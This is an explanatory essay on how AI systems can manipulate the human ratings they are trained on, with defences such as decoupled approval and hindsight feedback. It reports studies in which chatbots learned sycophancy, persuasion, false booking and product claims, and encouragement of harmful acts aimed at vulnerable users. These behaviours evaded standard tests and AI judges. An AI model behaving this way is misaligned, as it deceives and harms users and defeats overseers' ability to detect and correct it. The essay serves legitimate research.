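In the sensor model y = Cx + e, the matrix C stays the same whatever the controller does. A rater whose judgement shifts is more like a sensor that changes with the controller's input. Suppose a heater's current makes a thermometer read 1 degree low for every 5 degrees the heater adds. If the outside air is at 0 degrees, a controller that brings the reading up to 20 has heated the room to 25. An engineer who tests the thermometer with the heater off finds nothing wrong. Raters can likewise pass a test of their accuracy before training and then misjudge a system that has been talking to them.

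There are several ways to get a better rating without doing better work. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a restaurant, and the plan is a poor one:

- The chatbot can flatter the user by praising their courage, and the user gives a high rating because the answer was pleasant to read.
- It can persuade the user that restaurants rarely fail, so that the rating rests on a false belief.
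- Over many conversations it can change the user's preferences, so that they care less about security and sincerely value the same advice more.
- It can target its behaviour, giving candid advice to most people and praise only to those who reward it. Nobody's judgement has to change, because the chatbot learns which users already make a mistake it can exploit.

Persuasion and preference change aren't always harmful. A good teacher does both, which makes it hard to write a rule against them.

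### Preferences that change during the task

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning to people whose judgements change. It replaces the single reward function R with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ is everything in a person's mind that affects how they rate an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same action can earn different rewards at different times.

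In one of their examples, Bob uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories. He doesn't believe in them at first and rates being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, and he then rates the next one at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original views. We can count showing him nothing as 0, whether or not he believes in them. The table gives the total score for showing him a conspiracy theory at every step.

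| Number of steps | Scored by Bob's original preferences | Scored by his preferences at each step | Scored by his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |

Over two steps, this plan scores 200 points below doing nothing by Bob's original preferences and 200 points above it by his later ones. If he rates each step as it happens, the plan loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on every later one, so its total is higher than that of doing nothing from the third step. In general, a plan that loses c points once by changing somebody's mind and then gains g points at each later step scores higher than doing nothing if it lasts more than 1 + c/g steps.

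Carroll and colleagues prove a broader result for a person whose preferences can change permanently from one set to another. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without the change, the best plan over a long enough period always includes the change.

### Which preferences should count

A thermometer has a correct reading even when nobody knows it. Bob's correct rating is less clear, because he is sincere both before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring a system in such cases and find that each rule either rewards objectionable influence in some situations or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

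Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences seems to remove its reason to change them, because later preferences don't affect the score. But this rule can also keep people's preferences from changing. If Bob is already a believer when the designers record his preferences, then under this rule the system should keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Retraining on new ratings may not help, because a believer will ask for more of the same.

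The rule doesn't even prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every step at −10 once he is a poet.

There is also a good case for judging a system by people's later preferences, because people often understand what they want better once they have experienced the result. But the system may have created the preferences that favour it. If Bob's final preferences determine the score, the system can raise its score by influencing him, even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF for chatbots similar to this rule, because raters compare answers after reading them and being influenced by them.

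Recommender systems that maximise clicks are closer to the middle column of the table. Scoring each step by the person's preferences at the time respects the person as they are at that step, but it also rewards a system for briefly annoying people if that makes them easier to please afterwards.

Others have proposed using reflective preferences, roughly what people would want if they knew more and reasoned without bias. This would let designers discount a preference that somebody holds only because of manipulation. But designers first have to decide which preferences are reflective, which is itself a judgement about values. A person may never reach these preferences, so designers can't simply ask the person about them. Serving these preferences could also lead the person away from them, as serving Derek's ambition did.

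The most cautious of the eight rules allows a plan only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as having no system, so there is no need to choose between versions. The only plan it allows for Bob is to show him nothing.

We can't tell from the numbers which influence is acceptable. If the example were about piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, the table could stay the same, but most people would side with the later preferences. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by fitting other stories to Bob's numbers.

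Designers might try to avoid the problem by limiting how far ahead a system plans. With ratings at each step, a system that plans only one or two steps ahead gains nothing by influencing Bob. But a short planning horizon encourages clickbait, which gets a click now and makes users distrust later recommendations. A system that plans further ahead takes that loss into account, but it also has time for slower kinds of influence. The best horizon depends on which kind of influence the designers want to prevent.

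### How flattery affects ratings

Flattery can raise a rating immediately, so an AI system doesn't need a long plan to benefit from it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied flattery in advice about personal conflicts. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments to see how such endorsement affects the people who receive it.

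In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict in which most people thought the person asking for advice was wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took that person's side or didn't. In the other, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to take the user's side or not to.

In both experiments, participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted the flattering system more. They also became more convinced that they, or the person they had read about, were in the right. In the live conversations, participants who used the flattering chatbot gave 25% higher ratings of how right they had been, and were 10% less willing to repair the conflict. Flattery can therefore create a false belief as well as a good mood, and people who now believe they were right have another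 reason to rate the advice highly.

The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and again finds that flattery made people less willing to repair conflicts. The experiments show that participants' ratings favour flattery, but nobody trained a model on those ratings, so the experiments don't measure how much flattery a system would learn from them.

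Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed. However, among users who chose to leave feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than usual.

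Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the AI had written for them, so a rating given at the time can differ from the one the person would give later. Conversations with risky advice were rated higher, but they were also more often about relationships and health than about technical work, so the comparison doesn't show that the advice caused the higher ratings.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It still sometimes preferred the riskier answer. This result is direct evidence about a training signal, though the researchers didn't train a chatbot with the model.

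### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training for the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

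Before the release, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response, then began withdrawing it on 28 April. The user trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' immediate approval. In the same way, a second thermometer of the same design would be a poor check on the one affected by the heater.

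The episode is direct evidence that user ratings can contribute to flattery in a widely used system. We can't tell from it how much they contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory and newer data, and didn't separate their effects in its account.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help if flattery eventually disappoints users, as clickbait does, but it won't help if users stay satisfied with beliefs the system has encouraged, as Bob does.

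### Persuasion in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI systems can change opinions when they try. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who prepared in advance and earned bonuses for success, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

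The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. Their replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second to produce, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones. A rater who scores answers by how informative they seem could therefore reward false claims too.

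The systems also influenced behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI system gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

Most of the change in opinion didn't last. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about lasting changes in people's views, but it does little to protect training, because raters usually score an answer soon after reading it.

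These experiments show only that people can be influenced. The researchers instructed the systems to persuade and didn't train them on the participants' responses. The participants were also paid volunteers exchanging text with strangers, and people may respond differently to somebody they know.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on ratings can produce manipulation when nobody asks for it. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that already had safety training. It talked with simulated users, and another language model took the user's point of view and rated its replies from 1 to 10.

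The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with the new version. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from separate good and bad examples instead of comparisons.

They chose four kinds of task in which they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour.

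| Task | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk with users who want to do something harmful, such as drink or steal | Support for what they wanted to do | To encourage them, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip or event with a tool that always fails, unseen by the user | Hearing nothing about an error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking |
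| Advice to users who are unsure about a risky activity, such as trying smoking | Advice that led to the activity, which the simulation made enjoyable | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and advised her to watch the stock so nobody would notice. Harmful behaviour also increased when the researchers trained Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

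In another test, a trained chatbot wrote out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, it nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user. Such text doesn't necessarily reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence about whether the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.

### Targeting vulnerable users

Williams and colleagues first assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour. Many people would prefer honest advice in therapy-like conversations, so the researchers repeated the therapy-like task with a mixed group. Background notes described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behaved appropriately with the others.

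Harmful encouragement can raise a system's average rating even when few users like it, if the system gives it only to those users. Suppose most users rate honest advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while vulnerable users rate honest advice 3 and encouragement 9. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone honest advice earns an average of 7.90, and giving everyone encouragement earns 2.14. Encouraging only the vulnerable users earns 8.02, the highest of the three, because the other 98% still get honest advice and their ratings don't change.

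This works only if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. If it couldn't, encouraging users would improve its overall rating only when more than half of them were vulnerable. In further tests, Williams and colleagues therefore replaced the notes about gullibility with other clues and used equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. Even when the only clue was a favourite colour rather than a sign of weakness, the chatbot learned to encourage users who liked red, because that preference predicted a good rating.

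When both groups began with identical messages, the chatbot had to use the rest of the conversation to tell the groups apart. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

Targeted behaviour is hard to find with general tests. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original. When 2% of users were vulnerable, there were no differences. In a random sample of 100 conversations, a tester would expect only two with vulnerable users, and average ratings would look slightly better than before.

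### Safety training and AI judges

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour in two ways. First, they mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. This made little difference to harmful behaviour in the therapy-like task, even when safety examples made up to 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests might wrongly conclude that the problem was under control.

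In the second, a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried several versions, including one where GPT-4o-mini followed written principles and one where it scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. It instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge often let this through, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding such errors was deceptive.

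The judge did better in the therapy-like and political tasks, where it removed most of the openly harmful conversations. The chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples that the judge had accepted.

### Limits of simulated users

These experiments are the most direct evidence that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but all the ratings came from a language model that predicted how a user would respond. Real users might be less pleased by bad advice or notice sooner that a booking had failed. Some of the conditions were also artificial, such as a booking tool that never works. Williams and colleagues say they aimed to show that the behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does.

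They argue that the 2% finding makes realism less important, because only a small minority of real users need to give ratings like the simulated ones. This is reasonable as long as training can pick out that minority from noisier ratings. They didn't test the idea on people because repeatedly releasing such a chatbot and collecting ratings would be expensive and could raise ethical problems. They cite the human study by Wen and colleagues as support, but its reading experiment had the missing-passage problem described earlier.

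The experiments also don't show that a chatbot learned to change anybody's preferences in a lasting way. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming", meaning that the system exploits mistakes users already make. They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the users themselves. They tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, which might allow slower kinds of influence, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

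Paid annotators are harder to target than users, because an AI system usually has no information about who will rate its answer. It can still learn behaviour that raises ratings on average. But if annotators hold the conversations themselves, their messages can reveal enough about them for the system to adapt to each one.

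## Whether more raters give the protection that more sensors give

If an AI system can mislead one rater, a developer might hire five and follow the majority. The sensor theorem suggests this could work. When five thermometers measure the same room, an estimator can find the true temperature even if an attacker controls any two. Similarly, if five raters judge one answer as good or bad and at most two are wrong, the majority is right.

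Other papers have applied related ideas to AI. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes running several AI systems in parallel and acting only on an output that enough of them support. This rule comes from distributed computing, where a system needs 3f + 1 computers in total to tolerate f that may send false messages. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) uses medians and trimmed averages to limit the influence of dishonest evaluators of language-model output. Neither paper tests whether the sensor theorem's assumptions hold for human feedback, and we found no other that does, though one may exist. The comparison here is therefore our own, and it does not prove that the theorem holds for raters.

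The theorem assumes that at most s channels are corrupted, that the others follow a known model, that the state exists whether or not anyone measures it, and that the attacker is separate from the system being controlled.

### A limit on the number of corrupted channels

An attacker who wants to falsify one more sensor usually has to reach one more device, so it is reasonable to assume a limit on the number of false sensors. An AI system that has found a persuasive wrong argument can show it to every rater without extra effort. If the argument convinces 60% of people, about 60% of the raters in a larger panel will still be misled. Sensors can also fail together, as when two GPS receivers pick up the same counterfeit signal, but raters ordinarily face this problem because they all read the same output.

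The theorem also assumes that the set of corrupted sensors stays fixed, so a long record helps the estimator identify the corrupted ones. Raters don't fit this assumption well, because someone who falls for a false medical claim may still judge a computer program correctly. A rater's good record therefore doesn't show that they are right about the next answer.

Often only one user rates a conversation, so there is no second rating to check the first against. The chatbot that learned to exploit 2% of its simulated users could do so because the other 98% never rated what it told that 2%. Their ratings gave no protection, just as the thermometers in the house could not measure the temperature of the detached garage.

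### The five-rater calculation

Suppose five raters each give the wrong verdict on 20% of answers. The majority is wrong when three, four or five of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 = 0.058

where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three or four raters out of five.

Now suppose that half of each rater's errors come from one shared cause, such as a misleading log that all five read. The cause is present for 10% of answers, and all five raters are then wrong. For the other 90%, each rater errs independently with probability 1/9, which keeps the individual error rate at 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. Putting 1/9 into the formula above gives 0.0115, so the majority is wrong with probability

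0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0115 = 0.110

If every error comes from the shared cause, the five raters always agree, and the majority is wrong as often as one rater.

| Number of raters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared | Majority wrong, all errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% | 20% |

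When half the errors are shared, adding raters cannot bring the figure below 10%. The preprint *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If a misleading log raises each rater's error rate to 40%, a large enough panel still reaches the right verdict, but at 60%, adding raters makes a wrong verdict more likely.

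Shared causes of error also make agreement weaker evidence that a verdict is correct. With independent errors, a unanimous verdict from the five raters is wrong about once in 1,000 cases. With half the errors shared, it is wrong about once in six. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels made by people and AI systems, therefore allows for both a correct label and a shared bias as possible explanations when judges agree.

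### Shared errors among AI judges

Developers often use AI judges in place of people, and researchers can measure the judges' errors on thousands of questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models from a leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

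These similarities affect how models judge each other. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. It also found, across 130 models, that mistakes grow more alike as capability increases.

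A standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of judges. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In the five-rater example with half the errors shared, ρ is 0.44, so the five are worth 1.8 independent raters. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/ρ, or 2.25.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to the judgments of nine models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tests judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two answers. Its ten small-model judges are five openly available models, each used with two kinds of prompt.

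| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six and five small-model judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

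All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one question, and about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

The three newer models that Hossain and colleagues tested judged 92% of the main test's pairs correctly on average, and their majority vote was right on 93.3%. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the majority vote was right on 68% and the average judge on 71%. The judges shared most of their errors even though they came from three companies, the kind of variety that deVadoss and Artzt recommend so that components don't all fail in the same way. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number measures lost information and doesn't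 predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

### Shared errors among people

There is less evidence about people. By Kohli's estimate, ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, while the nine AI judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The human figure is rough because Kohli drew the ten labels at random from the combined answers of 100 people instead of following individual raters. The test also defined the correct answer as the one most of the 100 people chose, so it cannot detect errors that most of them shared, which are the errors that matter most for a majority vote.

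Other studies show that human errors can lean in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the least consistent annotators were systematically more permissive about harm than the most consistent ones, so their deviations don't cancel out. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of work on online labelling, reports that cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in how people process information, significantly affect the results. In the flattery experiments, flattering replies also raised the average rating. None of these studies gives a correlation for the raters who train chatbots, so we can't calculate how many independent raters a group of five is equivalent to.

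The correlation may also rise as people rely more on AI systems for information. Lang and colleagues speculate that AI systems will one day influence people's observations more directly, by telling them the outcomes of the systems' actions. Every rater who relied on such an account would share its errors.

### Honest raters and true answers

The estimator can recognise a false reading because it has a formula for what an honest sensor should read in any given state. There is no comparable formula for an honest rater. In Kohli's data, which researchers use to study disagreement, at least 80% of annotators agreed on only 179 of 1,000 questions. An unusual rating may come from a careless rater or from the only one who noticed a flaw, so discarding outliers can remove the best information. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers raters who misreport their preferences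 to pull the trained system towards their own views.

The theorem also requires a state that exists independently of the readings. A program's test results and the outcome of a booking are such states, and checking them can show that all five raters were wrong. But whether an answer is tactful depends on somebody's judgement. If the system has changed that judgement, as it changed Bob's, the designers have to decide whether the earlier or later judgement counts before they can call either one corrupted.

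The theorem's attacker is separate from the system under control, but in RLHF the AI system itself produces the output that misleads its raters. One rater's random slip is unlikely to happen again with a similar answer, so it doesn't push training in a consistent direction. But a style of answer that misleads most raters will keep misleading them, and training makes it more common. Raters' errors can therefore be mostly independent before training and mostly shared afterwards, so a panel's error rate on the original system's answers is a poor guide to its error rate on the trained system's.

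### Where raters have the advantage

In one respect, the sensor theorem covers a worse case than raters present, because it allows a corrupted sensor to report any number. Fawzi and colleagues mention that one could model an attacker with limited energy by restricting the size of the false readings, but they don't pursue the idea. Ratings already have a limited range. On a scale of 1 to 10, one false rating among ten can shift the average by at most 0.9 points.

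Influence on people has limits too. If flattery raises every rating by up to 1 point, an honest answer that deserves 2 points more still gets the higher rating. Extra raters don't reduce this error, but it can't exceed 1 point however many raters the flattery affects. Flattery can still change which answer is rated higher when the honest one is less than 1 point better. Similarly, *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) finds that in machine learning spread across many computers, plain averaging can do better than methods designed to resist extreme contributions when an attacker can change only the labels in the data.

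Developers can also choose raters who are unlikely to make the same mistakes. One rater might see the agent's commands while another sees only the result, or one might rate an answer immediately and another a month later, when the effect of persuasion has faded. *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory* (2013) used error-correcting codes to give online workers different questions about the same item. When the workers' information was independent, this worked better than asking them all the same question, but it made little difference when they all relied on one source.

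Hossain and colleagues' results show a similar benefit from mixing judges. The errors of the large and small models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small-model judges to the six large ones raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, even though the small ones were much less accurate. The panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better, at 93.3%, so independence doesn't always make up for weaker judges.

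One reliable checker can be more accurate than a panel of raters. A checker who is wrong 5% of the time is slightly more accurate than a majority vote of five independent raters who are each wrong 20% of the time. If half of those raters' errors are shared, a checker who is wrong 9% of the time does better than any number of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often missed it because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

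Finding the best judge requires some answers known to be correct. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that if an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the required number of known-correct answers by more than half.

### Guarantees for corrupted preference data

Several theories guarantee good results even when some ratings are false. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) study a fixed set of comparisons, of which an attacker may change up to a share ε by reversing the preference or altering the description of what the rater compared. The unaltered preferences follow the same kind of formula as in the model of partial observation, so a rater is more likely to choose the better option when the difference in reward is larger.

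The method looks for the rewards that best explain a fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons and ignores the rest. It alternates between fitting the rewards and dropping the comparisons that fit worst. This resembles the search for a state that explains the readings of all but s sensors. The method then chooses a policy cautiously, allowing for the remaining uncertainty about the rewards.

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and honest ratings would favour A by 80 to 20. An attacker switches ten votes from A to B, making the count 70 to 30. With ε = 10%, the method drops ten votes for B and fits its rewards to a count of 70 to 20. This gives A 78%, close to the honest 80%. Without an attack, the method would have dropped ten honest votes for B and given A 89%. The method therefore limits the error but doesn't remove it, whereas the sensor theorem guarantees exact recovery when there is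 no noise.

If the comparisons cover every relevant way in which outcomes can differ, the limit on the loss is roughly proportional to ε, the corrupted share of the data. Under weaker conditions, it grows with the square root or the fourth root of ε. Reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% divides the part of the limit that depends on ε by about 4, 2 or 1.4, respectively. The proofs also assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language models to future work.

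Later theories still assume a limit on corruption. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) extends the analysis to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) covers several agents learning together, again with a corrupted share ε. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for training robots, requires an estimated upper bound on the share of false labels.

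Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider an agent that collects ratings as it learns, with at most C reversed labels in K comparisons. Part of their upper bound on the total loss is proportional to C. If C stays fixed, that part becomes negligible per comparison as K grows. But if 5% of the labels are reversed throughout, C is 0.05K, and collecting more comparisons doesn't shrink that part per comparison.

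A small ε may be realistic for random mistakes. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reversed labels at random and measured the gap between a reward model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. The gap halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for one model and 33% for another. Deliberate corruption can have more effect per reversed label. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes recent attacks that reverse a small, carefully chosen set of preferences to steer training towards a particular policy.

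These guarantees hold only while ε stays within its limit, and a single cause that affects many raters can push it past that limit. Suppose a persuasive falsehood in answer B changes 40 of the 80 honest votes for A, so that B leads 60 to 40. A method that allows for 10% corruption drops ten votes for A, because they fit the majority worst. The count becomes 60 to 30, and support for the wrong answer rises from 60% to 67%.

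## Ways to keep human feedback accurate

Instead of adding raters, developers can change what the raters judge, when they judge it and how training uses their ratings.

### Rating one action while taking another

Suppose an office program can either sort the user's mail or press a button that adds 10 points to the user's next rating, whichever action is being rated. The user thinks sorting deserves 1 point and pressing the button deserves 0. In ordinary training the user rates each action after the program takes it, so sorting earns 1 point, pressing the button earns 10, and the program learns to press the button.

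*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes drawing two actions independently from the program's current policy. The program carries out one, the user rates the other, and training changes only how likely the rated action is. This is a version of the decoupled feedback in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, except that the feedback is about another action instead of another state.

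If the program presses the button half the time, half of all ratings are 10 points too high, whichever action the user is rating. Sorting then averages 1 + 5 = 6 points and pressing the button averages 0 + 5 = 5, so training favours sorting.

The general derivation is short. Let π(k) be the probability that the policy chooses action k, δ(k) the user's honest rating of k, and c the amount that the action actually taken adds to the rating. A policy gradient algorithm, which makes highly rated actions more likely, changes the policy on average in proportion to

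E[(δ(k) + c)∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k)∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

Here E means the average, and ∇log π(k) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. The last term splits into two separate averages because c depends on the action taken, which the algorithm drew independently of k. The second of those averages is zero, because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1:

E[∇log π(k)] = Σ π(k)∇log π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇1 = 0

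Only the honest ratings remain. In ordinary training, the rated action is the one taken, so c is high exactly when k is the button, and the split is not valid. Decoupling cancels the influence only on average, and the influence still makes individual updates noisier.

The proof assumes that influence raises the ratings of all actions equally. Putting the user in a good mood might raise them almost equally, but persuasion usually doesn't. For example, convincing a user that restaurants rarely fail raises the rating of advice to invest in one and lowers the rating of a warning against it. Suppose the button adds 10 points only to ratings of pressing it, and the program presses it with probability p. Pressing then averages 10p points and sorting averages 1, so training discourages pressing only while p is below 10%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that their method may still work when such actions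 are rare enough.

Decoupling suits an agent that moves objects or runs commands better than one that makes arguments, such as a chatbot. A rater has to read a chatbot's answer to rate it, so the answer can influence the rater even if the chatbot never sends it to anyone else.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The program stored each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push. A network trained beforehand on the true rewards supplied the approval ratings in place of people. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

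| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

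Most of the reduction in tampering came simply from using approval ratings. An approval rating already reflects an action's later effects, so the agent learns to maximise only the next rating. Agents trained this way moved the blocks when they came across them but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with policy gradients it brought the rate down to that of an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

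### Rating after the consequences are known

A user who rates investment advice at the end of a conversation is rating how they expect it to turn out, and the chatbot can make that expectation too hopeful. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collects the rating after the rater has seen the outcome. Because exposing people to real bad outcomes would be costly and raise ethical problems, a language model simulates the outcomes.

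The main test used a shop chatbot. A customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and can choose from three products whose features only the chatbot can see. After the conversation, the customer buys a product or leaves. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the service at that point. With hindsight feedback, a simulator first shows the customer whether the product meets the requirement. The simulator doesn't receive the conversation, so a false claim by the chatbot can't change the simulated result.

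The researchers measured true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. They put the ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. When trained on immediate ratings, a small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, reached an average rating of 0.97 but a true utility of −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight feedback, its rating was 0.41 and its true utility was 0.18. True utility was 0.12 when the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes used for that feedback.

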